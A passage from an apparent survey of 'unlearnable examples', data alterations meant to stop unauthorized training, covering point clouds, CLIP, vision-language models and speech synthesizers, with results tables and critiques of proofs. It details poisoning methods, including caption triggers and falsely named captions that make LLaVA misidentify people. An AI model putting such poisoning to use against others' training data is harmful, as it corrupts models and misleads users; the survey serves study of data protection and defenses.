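The degeneracy argument explains only part of the gap. It doesn't apply when error-minimizing noise is bounded by a coordinate limit instead of a penalty, yet PointNet still reached 82.98% accuracy with that noise. The feature-collision loss under the same limit lowered accuracy to 59.52%, so the choice of loss mattered even without a penalty. The penalized noise also didn't always vanish. On PointNet++ it had a Chamfer distance of 0.00132, more than FC-EM's 0.00089, and still did little damage. The plain training loss probably fails to give each class a clear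 cue, the same problem that Liu, Zhao and Liu later found on graphs.

FC-EM's lead was smaller on ScanObjectNN, a set of 2,309 training scans of real objects in 15 classes. It lowered accuracy from 74.87% to 33.21% for PointNet, from 85.54% to 27.71% for PointNet++ and from 81.07% to 23.41% for DGCNN. Class-targeted error-maximizing noise under the coordinate limit lowered DGCNN's accuracy almost as much, to 26.68%. On synthetic scans of 100 faces, FC-EM reduced PointNet's accuracy from 98.1% to 11.0%. The supposedly degenerate error-minimizing noise with a penalty also worked fairly well on the faces, reducing accuracy to 50.9%.

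Zhu and colleagues also altered brain blood vessel scans used to train networks to detect aneurysms. PointNet++ and DGCNN trained on the altered scans labelled every vessel as healthy, although the Chamfer distance between the altered and original scans was only 0.00009.

Leaving a few clouds clean undoes most of the poison's effect. When Zhu and colleagues left 1% of ModelNet40 unaltered, about 98 objects or two or three per class, accuracy rose from 27.67% to 65.24%. With 90% of the clouds poisoned, accuracy was 79.42%, in the same range as for image poisons. Stopping training early doesn't help a scraper, however, because clean test accuracy stays low from the start.

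IF-Defense, which purifies a cloud by reconstructing the object's surface, worked best of the countermeasures tested. It brought PointNet's accuracy to 75.73%, compared with 87.12% on clean clouds processed the same way. Adversarial training reached only about 50%.

### A rotation and a size for each class

*Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces UMT, which rotates and shrinks all the clouds of a class in the same way, much as CUDA blurs all the images of a class with one filter. UMT uses no gradients, surrogate model or distance penalty. Largely the same group had earlier proposed *PointAPA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which only rotated the clouds and lowered accuracy by 40.6 to 73.1 percentage points.

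In UMT's default version, a point $x$ in a cloud of class $c$ becomes

$$x'=\lambda_c\,R_x(a_c)\,R_y(b_c)\,R_z(g_c)\,x,\qquad R_z(g)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos g&-\sin g&0\\ \sin g&\cos g&0\\ 0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$R_x$ and $R_y$ are the corresponding rotations about the other two axes. The program draws $a_c$ and $b_c$ between 0° and 15°, $g_c$ between 0° and 120°, and the scaling factor $\lambda_c$ between 0.6 and 0.8. For 40 classes, it draws four angles per axis, which gives 64 combinations, and randomly assigns 40 of them to the classes.

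Suppose that chairs get $a=10°$, $b=5°$, $g=90°$ and $\lambda=0.7$, and that one chair has a point at (0.5, 0.2, 0.4). Rotating the point by $g$ about the z axis moves it to (−0.2, 0.5, 0.4). Rotating it by $b$ about the y axis then moves it to (−0.164, 0.5, 0.416), and rotating it by $a$ about the x axis moves it to (−0.164, 0.420, 0.496). Multiplying by $\lambda$ gives (−0.115, 0.294, 0.347). The x coordinate has changed by 0.615, nearly eight times the limit of 0.08 in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but the chair keeps its proportions because all its points get the same rotations and scaling.

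An authorized user can reverse the change exactly. The inverse of a rotation matrix is its transpose, so

$$x=\frac1{\lambda_c}\,R_z(g_c)^{\top}R_y(b_c)^{\top}R_x(a_c)^{\top}x'.$$

For the chair, the user divides by 0.7 and then turns the point back by 10°, 5° and 90°, in that order. The owner has to send only four numbers per class, or 160 for ModelNet40, and the user can tell from each cloud's label which four to use. Networks trained on the restored clouds were about as accurate as those trained on the originals. FC-EM has no comparable key, so a data owner who used it would have to send authorized users the original data.

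Experiments on ModelNet10, a ten-class subset of ModelNet40, confirm that the networks learn the class transformation. A PointNet trained on class-wise rotations scored 99.67% on test clouds given their own class's rotation, 10.68% on clouds given another class's rotation and 29.85% on clean clouds. When each training cloud was given its own random rotation instead, clean test accuracy was 91.52%, slightly higher than with unrotated training clouds.

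Part of the damage may come from the mismatch between training and test clouds. Networks trained on clean ModelNet10 objects scored 91.14% on clean test objects but only 67.73% on test objects transformed by UMT. Scaling all the training clouds by 0.8, which adds no information about the class, also reduced PointNet's accuracy from 89.32% to 79.41%.

### The Gaussian-mixture theorem

Wang and colleagues support UMT with a theorem about a much simpler problem. The problem has two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each item is a point $x$ in $d$ dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $y\mu$ and the same spread in every direction. The best classifier for clean data predicts the sign of $\mu^\top x$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(\|\mu\|)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

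After each class gets its own rotation $R_\pm$ and scale $\lambda_\pm$, the data are still Gaussian, with means $\pm\lambda_\pm R_\pm\mu$ and standard deviations $\lambda_\pm$. The best boundary between the altered classes is generally curved:

$$A\,x^\top x+B^\top x+C=0,$$

$$A=\lambda_-^{-2}-\lambda_+^{-2},\qquad B=2\big(\lambda_-^{-1}R_-+\lambda_+^{-1}R_+\big)\mu,\qquad C=2d\ln\frac{\lambda_-}{\lambda_+}.$$

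A classifier that has learned this boundary predicts +1 where the left side is positive. Wang and colleagues bound its accuracy on clean data with a Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on the probability of extreme values. They conclude that, for any nonzero $\mu$, some choice of rotations and scales makes this classifier less accurate than the one trained on clean data. Their condition for this result is that $B^\top\mu/A$ is strongly negative.

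The proof divides by $A$ without reversing the inequality when $A$ is negative. As written, it works only if the positive class has the larger scale, but swapping the class names can ensure this. The condition then requires at least one of the rotations to turn $\mu$ by more than 90°. UMT's main angle goes up to 120°, so some of its random draws meet this requirement, but probably most do not.

The two classes don't need different rotations. Suppose $\|\mu\|=1$, so the clean classifier is right 84% of the time. If both classes are rotated by 120° about an axis perpendicular to $\mu$ and shrunk almost equally, the learned boundary points the wrong way, and clean accuracy falls to $\Phi(-0.5)$, or about 31%. The theorem shows that training on rotated data can spoil performance on unrotated data, but it doesn't explain why one transformation per class was so much more effective in the experiments.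 It also has little relevance to real clouds, because the numerical part of the proof sets $d=3$ and so treats an entire object as one point in space.

### Results on drawn and scanned objects

The table shows clean test accuracy in percent, averaged over 12 networks. A twist turns each point by an angle proportional to its z coordinate, and a shear shifts x and y in proportion to z.

| Dataset (classes) | Clean | Rotation | Rotation and scaling | With twist | With twist and shear |
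|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet10 (10) | 89.61 | 38.50 | 23.61 | 27.27 | 23.19 |
| ModelNet40 (40) | 85.89 | 31.17 | 14.09 | 13.19 | 13.36 |
| ShapeNetPart (16) | 97.46 | 56.89 | 30.70 | 38.52 | 35.02 |
| ScanObjectNN (15) | 66.91 | 55.87 | 25.35 | 24.44 | 21.70 |
| KITTI (2) | 98.84 | 55.71 | 47.26 | 51.15 | 57.09 |

The first three datasets are synthetic and the last two are real scans. On ModelNet40, rotation and scaling reduced the accuracy of PointNet to 8.30%, PointNet++ to 18.71% and DGCNN to 11.60%, all well below the accuracies under FC-EM. But on ScanObjectNN, PointNet++ had an accuracy of 49.41% under UMT, compared with 27.71% under FC-EM. Rotation alone had little effect there, perhaps because real scans already face in different directions.

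KITTI contains two classes, people and vehicles, cut out of driving scans, so an average accuracy of 47.26% is close to chance. That average includes RIConv++, a network whose output doesn't depend on how an object is turned, and on which the poison failed completely. RIConv++ scored 99.80% on KITTI after training on rotated and scaled clouds, and adding the twist and the shear lowered this only to 99.34%.

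Wang and colleagues also tested UMT on point clouds of rooms, where the network must label every point, for instance as wall or table. The share of correct labels fell from about 75% to 15.89% with PointNet++ and to 25.61% with a transformer. With a third method, SegNN, it fell only from 79.00% to 66.41%.

### Random rotation and rescaling

Wang and colleagues tested whether the random rotation and scaling that developers routinely apply to point clouds during training would erase UMT's cue. Ten networks averaged 84.86% accuracy on clean ModelNet40 data. With UMT-poisoned data, they averaged 19.63% under random rotation alone and 29.60% under random scaling alone, because each left a cue that a network could still use. Applying both raised the average to 56.19%, with PointMLP reaching 78.94%, RIConv++ 78.04%, and PointNet++ only 34.44%.

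Wang and colleagues count this as evidence of robustness because the average is still 28.67 points below the clean figure. But their random changes were limited. Each rotation used the same angle for all three axes, which covers only a small part of the possible orientations. The random scaling factors ran from 0.8 to 1.25, so a class shrunk to 0.6 ended between 0.48 and 0.75, and one shrunk to 0.8 between 0.64 and 1. These ranges overlap only partly, so a model can still use size to help identify the class. Wang and colleagues also didn't report clean training with the same random changes, so the changes themselves may account for some of the remaining gap.

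A scraper could remove the size cue by scaling every cloud to the same size, a common preprocessing step. Wang and colleagues rejected shifts in position as a poison because ordinary preprocessing defeats them too easily, and the same objection seems to apply to scaling. That would leave only the rotation, and RIConv, an earlier version of RIConv++, can ignore it. On ModelNet40 with class-wise rotation only, RIConv scored 88.25%.

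Twist and shear are meant to close this gap. In the notes to their code, *UnlearnablePC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the default version as fragile to networks that ignore rotation and the versions with extra transformations as robust. According to the paper, no existing network is designed to ignore twist and shear. They are weak cues, however, and five networks trained on data with only these two transformations still averaged 60.79% accuracy on ModelNet10. When the scraper applied random versions of all four transformations to data carrying all four, the average over four networks rose from 24.45% to 48.46%.

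Zhu and colleagues did not test random rotation or rescaling against FC-EM. FC-EM's noise turns with the object, so rotation wouldn't blur the noise as it does UMT's cue. It is unknown whether a network would still recognize the noise at every angle.

### How visible the changes are

FC-EM leaves an object in place but disturbs its surface, and Zhu and colleagues concede that some points bunch together and leave other areas sparse. A heavier penalty makes the noise less visible but also less effective. With $\beta=5$, the Chamfer distance halved to 0.00043 and PointNet's accuracy rose to 46.43%. With a lighter penalty of $\beta=0.4$, accuracy fell only to 25.36%, while the distance rose to 0.00197, well into the visible range.

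UMT's default version keeps the shape intact, so a single cloud can look normal. The Chamfer distance doesn't measure how noticeable the change is. If a sphere of radius 1 shrinks to 0.7, it is still a sphere, but the distance is about 0.18, or 180 times Zhu and colleagues' threshold. The change is easier to notice in a whole dataset, where every chair has the same odd tilt. Its visibility also depends on which axis is vertical, because a 120° turn either makes a chair face another way or tips it over. Neither team asked volunteers whether they could spot the changes.

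Neither method seems to have had a direct successor in 2025 or 2026. PointAPA has drawn some attention in road safety research, including *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026), which deals with public datasets for self-driving cars.

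## Paired images and text, 2024–2026

Most of the poisons described so far tie a cue to a class label. Photographs on the web usually have captions instead of class labels, and few captions are identical. CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model, learns from images paired with captions. Its image encoder and text encoder are networks that turn their inputs into lists of numbers. *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (2023) describes CLIP's training as raising the similarity of real pairs in the data and lowering the similarity of artificial pairs, in which an image gets another image's caption.

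For a batch of $N$ pairs, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}\right].$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The left fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct caption for image $i$, and the right fraction is the probability it gives to the correct image for caption $i$.

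In a batch of 128 pairs at a temperature of 0.07, CLIP's starting value, suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of the others. The correct caption then gets a probability of 12%, and the loss for matching the image to its caption is 2.1. Noise that raises the similarity with the correct caption to 0.5 raises the probability to 70% and lowers the loss to 0.35.

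A class-wise pattern cannot lower the loss that far. Suppose the batch contains ten equally common kinds of picture, and all pictures of a kind carry the same pattern. A model that recognizes the patterns perfectly can narrow the choice from 128 captions to about 13, which lowers the loss from 4.9 to about 2.6. To lower the loss further, it has to use the picture itself. The owner also has no class labels for assigning the patterns.

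### Poisoning without labels

He, Zha and Katabi had encountered the same difficulty with images alone in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2022). They studied SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, which learn from unlabelled images by giving similar features to two views of the same picture, each cropped and recoloured at random. To measure accuracy, they froze the trained network and fitted a linear classifier to its features, using clean labelled images.

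Noise made for classifiers did much less damage to SimCLR, which learns features without labels. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR reached 91.8% accuracy on clean data, 91.3% with Huang and colleagues' error-minimizing noise, and 81.5% with Fowl and colleagues' error-maximizing noise. Someone who scraped poisoned images could therefore avoid most of the damage by learning features without labels and adding the labels afterwards.

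He and colleagues replaced the classification loss in the min-min objective with the contrastive loss and passed the gradients back through the random crops and colour changes. With the usual noise limit of 8/255, separate noise for each image lowered SimCLR's accuracy to 44.9%. The strongest poisons lowered MoCo's accuracy to 55.1% and BYOL's to 56.9%. These are large drops, but all three networks stayed far above the 10% expected from guessing.

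The noise made against SimCLR was not linearly separable by class, unlike successful noise for classifiers. Instead, the network learned to match two views of an altered image by recognizing the noise they shared. This shortcut gave the two views almost identical features, while two views of a clean image could have very different ones.

Adding the altered images to clean ones also made SimCLR less accurate than training on the clean images alone, which had mostly not happened with classifiers. With 90% of the images altered, SimCLR reached 59.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% from the clean 10% alone. With 50% altered, the gap was only 1.5 points. The best countermeasure, which dropped random pixels during training and reconstructed them from the rest of the image, restored accuracy to 85.6%.

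### A trigger for each caption

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, extended unlearnable examples to captioned images. In their scenario, someone posts photographs and text on a social network, and a scraper trains CLIP on the posts. Designed patterns such as CUDA's blur are assigned by class label, which captioned images lack, so the team started from the two optimized methods, error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise, and used CLIP's loss in both. They left out class-targeted error-maximizing noise because it is hard to choose a wrong caption to target.

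Their own method, multi-step error minimization (MEM), also adds a trigger, a few extra words at the start of the caption. The joint objective is

$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\;\mathbb E_{(I,T)}\Big[\min_f\;\mathcal L\big(f(I+\delta,\;T\oplus t)\big)\Big],\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\frac{8}{255},$$

where $T\oplus t$ is the caption $T$ with the trigger $t$ attached.

The procedure alternates between updating the surrogate, the noise and the trigger. It trains the surrogate as usual on the altered pairs, then updates the noise with projected gradient steps. Unlike the image method, it shuffles the captions within the batch before each noise step but leaves every trigger with its own image. A photograph of two dogs may then appear with its own trigger followed by a sentence about a bride. Because the trigger is the only text that still belongs to the image, the gradient makes the noise match the trigger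 instead of the caption.

The trigger starts as the word "the" or "a" repeated. The program uses the same kind of gradient score as *Make Text Unlearnable*, but only to shortlist replacement words. It then works through the trigger from front to back, tries the shortlisted words and keeps the combinations with the lowest actual loss. Checking the actual loss helps because the gradient score had been poor at predicting the size of a change. The procedure stops once the loss falls below 0.01, when the surrogate gives the correct partner a probability of about 99%.

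The triggers presumably have to differ between pairs, because starting every caption with the same three words would not help a model tell the captions apart. The team's plot of the features fits this explanation. Transformed copies of a photograph and its various captions formed one cluster under a clean model, but under the poisoned model the copies were spread apart, each close only to its own caption.

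### Retrieval before and after

Liu and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on three sets of captioned photographs: Flickr8K (6,000 training images), Flickr30K (29,000) and MS-COCO (82,783). Each image has five captions. They tested whether each model could find the right captions for clean photographs. In the table, the percentage is Hit@10, or how often the right caption appears among the model's top ten. The second number is the right caption's median rank, where higher is worse.

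| Training data | Flickr8K | Flickr30K | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 22.7% / 58 | 46.5% / 12 | 65.1% / 5 |
| Error-minimizing, image only | 13.8% / 117 | 9.6% / 197 | 1.7% / 1,213 |
| Error-maximizing, image only | 12.9% / 110 | 36.7% / 26 | 63.8% / 5 |
| MEM, three words | 4.1% / 304 | 3.8% / 412 | 1.7% / 1,705 |
| MEM, five words | 3.8% / 308 | 3.9% / 445 | 0.8% / 1,883 |
| Random guessing | 1.2% / 727 | 1.0% / 711 | 0.2% / 3,419 |

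MEM did the most damage on all three datasets, but the models still did better than guessing, with median ranks between 42% and 63% of the random values. Searching from caption to photograph instead gave similar results.

The trigger mattered most on the small datasets. On the larger MS-COCO, plain error-minimizing noise already reduced Hit@10 to 1.7%, the same as MEM with three words, though the trigger still worsened the median rank. Liu and colleagues argue that fewer captions resemble one another in a small dataset, so a model has difficulty linking each caption to its own noise. In a larger dataset, they argue, the noise for similar captions can follow a common pattern.

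Error-maximizing noise barely affected the model trained on MS-COCO. When the surrogate was a classifier, its mistakes followed a pattern, but an image pushed away from its caption can move towards any of thousands of other captions, so the mistakes probably don't give the model a consistent cue. A longer attack might have worked better, since the number of gradient steps mattered so much on CIFAR-10.

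The noise and triggers were computed with a ResNet-50 image encoder but also worked on other encoders trained from scratch. On Flickr30K, the median rank rose from 10 to 404 for a ResNet-101 and from 9 to 343 for a vision transformer. It is unclear which version of MEM produced these figures. The paper labels them as the three-word version, but the ResNet-50 results beside them match the five-word version on both Flickr datasets and neither version on MS-COCO.

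### Three odd words

The triggers are much easier to notice than the image noise. One altered MS-COCO caption reads "Conde matsu grinding a man and two dogs in the snow." A Flickr30K caption about a bride at a photo shoot begins "The baked instaa". Such captions would puzzle readers, and a scraper could find many of the triggers with a spelling checker.

Liu and colleagues therefore also restricted the search to words that BERT considered plausible in context. The dogs' caption then began "There he saw a man", which is ordinary English. These triggers were weaker, with median ranks 11% to 20% lower than before. They can also change the meaning, as when the bride's caption became "I was like a bride". (Researchers have since tried MEM's triggers on models that handle only text.)

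Deleting the trigger almost completely disables MEM. In *T2UE*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on MEM's altered images with their original captions, to represent users who do not want odd words in their posts. On Flickr30K, Hit@10 was 47.6% with the three-word version's noise, compared with 49.3% on clean data. Plain error-minimizing noise, which uses no trigger, reduced it to 5.5%. Shuffling the captions probably explains this, because it makes the noise match the trigger and little else. If a scraper strips the first words from every caption, plain error-minimizing noise would protect the owner better than MEM.

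Ma and colleagues' own method computes noise from the caption alone, so an owner can use an outside protection service without showing it the photograph. A generator network turns the caption and random numbers into noise. The team trained the generator by adding its noise to images and lowering the contrastive loss of a frozen, pretrained CLIP. On Flickr30K, the generator's noise reduced Hit@10 to 18.2%. Noise computed from the image itself reduced it further, while MEM's noise without its trigger reduced it much less. When given a fixed text for each CIFAR-10 class, the generator produced class-wise noise that left a ResNet-18 at 10.02% accuracy.

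### Faces and pretrained CLIP

Liu and colleagues' other experiment was closer to what a scraper would do. They fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP on PubFig, a set of 58,797 photographs of 200 public figures, and tested whether it could match new photographs with names. Because CLIP could already identify many of these people, the team gave them new names.

Fine-tuning on clean pairs raised Hit@10 from about 3% to between 80.7% and 94%, depending on the image encoder. Fine-tuning on pairs poisoned with MEM's three-word version gave 6.7% for a ResNet-50 and 6% for a ResNet-101. Most of the published percentages are multiples of 1/150, so the test apparently had 150 photographs. Guessing would then score 6.7%, so the two models had learned nothing useful about identifying the people in the photographs.

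The vision transformer, however, scored 93.3%, compared with 94% on clean pairs. The protection had failed, although Liu and colleagues call this reduced efficacy. Architecture alone cannot explain the failure, because the same type of transformer had been vulnerable when trained from scratch. Its pretrained features probably let it link faces with names before it learned the noise. In *A3*, Wang et al. (2025) also got a pretrained CLIP to learn from unlearnable images, with only a few examples per class.

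### Redirecting a model's attention

Large vision-language models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, write answers to questions about images. They split an image into patches and a question into word pieces, and a language model reads all of these pieces, called tokens, before it writes the answer one token at a time. Scrapers normally fine-tune such a model from public weights instead of training a new one. The training loss is

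$$\mathcal L_{\text{train}}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_j\log p_\theta\big(y_{i,j}\mid y_{i,<j},\,x_i,\,t_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $t_i$ a question and $y_{i,j}$ the $j$-th token of the answer. Unlike CLIP, the model has a definite output to learn for every item, so a cue again has something to attach to. But the model also brings a great deal of knowledge from pretraining, and if the owner alters only the image or only the question, it can rely on the other.

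In *To See is Not to Learn*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) alter the image and the question but not the answer. Their method, MMGuard, adds noise of up to 8/255 to the image and inserts a short trigger into the question. As in MEM, it uses gradient scores to shortlist trigger words, then checks the actual loss before choosing one. In MMGuard, the check also matters because an inserted word can change how the model splits the neighbouring words into tokens.

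MMGuard's main addition is a loss for the surrogate's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on every other. For a group of tokens $S$ and a group of targets $R$, it is

$$\ell(S,R)=\frac1{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U_R\,\big\|\,\bar A_k(S)\big).$$

Here $\bar A_k(S)$ is the average distribution of attention from the tokens in $S$ at layer $k$, $U_R$ is the uniform distribution over the targets, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. With four targets, the loss is 1.6 if each receives 5% of the attention and 0.22 if each receives 20%.

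One version of MMGuard uses this attention loss to direct attention from the answer to the trigger, from the answer to the most heavily altered image patches, and from the trigger to those patches. Another only requires the answer's attention to differ from its pattern on the clean item. Both add the attention loss to $\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$ and minimize the sum. The error-maximizing variants negate $\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$ but leave the attention loss unchanged.

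Between updates of the noise and trigger, each surrogate takes a few fine-tuning steps on the altered data. Skipping these steps weakened the protection substantially, although an untrained surrogate had been enough for text classifiers. A pretrained model presumably has to adapt before its gradients indicate which cues it will learn.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound. If the fine-tuned model's attention loss towards the trigger or the altered patches is at most $\eta$, then its attention on altered and clean inputs differs by at least $1-\sqrt{\eta/2}$, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\eta=0.08$, the difference is at least 0.8. This is almost self-evident for the trigger, because a clean question has no trigger to attend to. For the image, the proof treats the altered patches as absent from the clean picture, but they are still there without the noise, and the model can attend to them.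 The bound also assumes that the model has already learned the shortcut, and it does not show that the model's answers get worse.

### Results on unseen models

When the scraper fine-tuned the surrogate itself, Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy often fell to around or below its level before fine-tuning. An owner rarely knows which model a scraper will use, so results on other models matter more. The table gives accuracy on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans. The team computed the alterations on Qwen3-VL-4B and MiniCPM-V-4 and tested them on five models from other families. "MMGuard" is the version with fixed attention paths.

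| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | Image noise | Trigger | Both | MMGuard | MMGuard, error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.0% | 58.8% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 55.4% | 52.1% | 53.2% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 37.5% | 52.1% | 49.5% | 49.7% | 48.8% | 46.2% | 47.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 53.9% | 59.2% | 57.4% | 56.8% | 55.9% | 55.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.3% | 52.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% | 50.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
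| GLM-4.1V | 0.0% | 58.9% | 52.3% | 53.7% | 52.3% | 52.1% | 51.3% |

MMGuard lowered accuracy by 3.8 to 6.8 points, so a scraper who starts with Llama, Gemma or GLM still gets most of the benefit of the data. However, the very low starting scores of these three models are partly misleading. Scoring requires an exact match with an accepted answer, so part of their gain probably came from learning the expected answer format rather than the content. LLaVA and InternVL already did reasonably well before fine-tuning. MMGuard removed about 40% of LLaVA's gain and 70% of InternVL's, which suggests that it interferes with learning the content.

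The other datasets show drops of similar size. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, GLM scored 68.5% with MMGuard and 76.5% with clean data. The test sets are small, so single results are unreliable. For example, image noise alone raised Llama's accuracy on RealWorldQA by 4.8 points, or about seven of 153 questions. But MMGuard lowered accuracy for all five models on all six datasets, so the overall effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

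The error-maximizing variants were about as strong as the error-minimizing ones. This was also true on CIFAR-10, but not with CLIP. Error-minimizing alterations often reduced the scraper's training loss to between a tenth and a hundredth of its value on clean data, while with error-maximizing ones the loss levelled off well above the clean value, which could alert a scraper that something was wrong.

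The protection remained effective under eight fine-tuning methods, including one that updated every weight. Purifying the images with a diffusion model reduced the loss of accuracy to about four points in the cases tested, and cleaning both the images and the text reduced it to below four. Adversarial training was a poor remedy because it lowered the scraper's accuracy on RealWorldQA by about 28 points even on clean data.

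Zhao and colleagues also asked three members of their own team and three language models to rate 60 altered items from 1 to 3. The average naturalness rating for images fell from 3.00 to 2.52, so noise at the standard limit of 8/255 was visible to these raters. For text, the average fell from 2.86 to 2.00, the rating for wording that is odd but understandable.

### Another person's name

Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Pixel* that large vision-language models resist the earlier methods, and they put the protection in fluently worded captions instead. To stop LLaVA 1.5 from identifying Donald Trump, they had a language model rewrite the captions of his photographs to mention Joe Biden, then fine-tuned LLaVA on these pairs together with a general set of captioned images. The captions mention both men in one variant and only Biden in the stronger one.

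The table shows how often the fine-tuned model correctly identified Trump in 200 clean test photographs, for different numbers of training photographs of him.

| Training data | 100 photographs | 20 photographs | 10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| Error-maximizing noise, targeted | 98.5% | 85.5% | 64% |
| MEM | 98% | 83% | 70% |
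| Caption names both men | 93.5% | 91% | 84% |
| Caption names only Biden | 0% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Caption names only Biden, plus image noise | 81.5% | 54.5% | 41.5% |

The captions that name only Biden were by far the most effective, while those that also gave the right name had little effect. The Biden-only captions are not unlearnable examples in the usual sense. LLaVA learns to produce the caption, so the caption serves as the label, and a model that learns to call Trump "Biden" has learned the wrong label it was given. Yi and colleagues maintain that their method introduces no factual misinformation, yet they call the altered items "incorrect pairs" when describing their objective.

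The method's drawback for an owner is that readers of a post also see the wrong name, and the other person may object. The paper gives 5% as a sufficient poison rate, but that appears to be a share of the whole training set, in which none of the person's photographs had a correct caption. The paper doesn't show what happens if a scraper also finds correctly captioned pictures of the same person. Such pictures would be easy to find for someone photographed as often as Trump.

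The comparison also puts the earlier methods at a disadvantage. An unlearnable example can stop a model from learning something new, but it can't remove what the model already knows, and LLaVA may well have recognized Trump from pretraining. Liu and colleagues had renamed their celebrities to avoid this problem, but Yi and colleagues kept the real names.

Their test on other celebrities had similar results. With 70 photographs under another celebrity's name, accuracy fell to 0% for ten of eleven pairs. The exception was Brad Pitt under Sandra Bullock's name, at 51.1%. Adding noise to correctly captioned images raised accuracy to between 98.6% and 100%. The lowest accuracy without the noise was 46.7%, for Tom Hanks.

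Adding noise to the falsely captioned images usually undid the captions' effect. For Angelina Jolie, accuracy rose from 0% to between 94.4% and 97.8%. A likely reason is that the model learned to connect the false name with the noise instead of the face, so a clean photograph no longer prompted the wrong answer.

### Image noise or wording

The two papers on large vision-language models differ on whether the image or the text contributes more to the effect. In Zhao and colleagues' ablation, removing the image noise reduced protection more than removing the trigger did, and they describe the trigger as an activator for the noise. Yi and colleagues found that the wording produced nearly all of the effect and that image noise usually weakened it.

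The two teams disagree less than they seem to, because they changed different kinds of text. Zhao and colleagues added words to the question, which is part of the model's input, while Yi and colleagues replaced a name in the text that the model learns to write. The result from Yi and colleagues shows that training on false answers has a strong effect, but it gives little evidence about whether an owner who keeps the answers true should alter the image or the question.

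Zhao and colleagues' results on unseen models do not support their ranking of image noise and the trigger. Averaged over the five models on VQA-RAD, image noise alone lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and the trigger alone by 3.5, so neither was clearly dominant. Using both without the attention loss lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, barely more than the trigger alone. MMGuard, which adds the attention loss, lowered it by 5.5 points, so the attention loss accounted for most of the improvement over either component alone.

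## Speech synthesis and music generation, 2024–2026

A speech synthesizer turns written text into spoken audio. Given recordings of a person, it can speak in that person's voice. This helps people with speech impairments, but fraudsters also use it. In one case, criminals posed as a German boss and tricked the head of a British subsidiary into transferring $243,000.

Unlearnable examples apply when someone fine-tunes a pretrained synthesizer on a few minutes of a person's speech, because fine-tuning is training. Many newer synthesizers can also copy a voice from a single short clip supplied with the text, without changing the model's weights. Because this involves no training, protecting the clip requires an adversarial example that makes the model misidentify the speaker. AntiFake, a tool from 2023, alters the clip so that the networks that summarize a voice represent it as a different speaker's.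 *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies earlier voice protections by whether they target a synthesizer's training or its use.

### Measuring a failed copy

A speech synthesizer can fail by being unintelligible or by sounding like the wrong person, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. Researchers measure intelligibility by transcribing the synthetic speech with a speech recognizer, usually OpenAI's Whisper, and calculating the word error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended text.

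The word error rate can exceed 100%. If the text has ten words and the recognizer outputs thirteen unrelated ones, it has made ten substitutions and three insertions, a rate of 130%. Even on the original recordings from LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook readings, the recognizer's rate was 14% to 16% in the studies below, so a cloned voice with a rate of about 20% is nearly as clear as the real speaker.

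Speaker similarity measures how closely synthetic speech matches the real speaker's voice. A speaker-recognition network converts each recording into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the synthetic and real speech. A score above 0.25 commonly counts as a successful copy.

A good poison raises the clone's word error rate and lowers its similarity while leaving the owner's recordings pleasant to listen to. Two other scores compare an altered recording with the original. Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the rise and fall in loudness match over short stretches of the two recordings. Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ), which runs from −0.5 to 4.5, predicts how listeners would rate the altered version. Some teams also had listeners rate recordings on a scale from 0 to 5.

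### One loss out of eight

In *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024), Zhang, Yang and colleagues adapted error-minimizing noise to fine-tuned synthesizers and called their method Pivotal Objective Perturbation (POP). Two of them, Zhang and Huang, had made HiddenSpeaker.

Error-minimizing noise needs a loss to minimize, and a synthesizer has many. BERT-VITS2, which combines a language model with a voice generator, trains the generator on a sum of eight:

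$$\mathcal L_G=\mathcal L_{\text{recon}}+\mathcal L_{\text{kl}}+\mathcal L_{\text{dur}}+\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\mathcal L_{\text{fm}}+\mathcal L_{\text{DurD}}+\mathcal L_{\text{score}}+\mathcal L_{\text{encoder}}.$$

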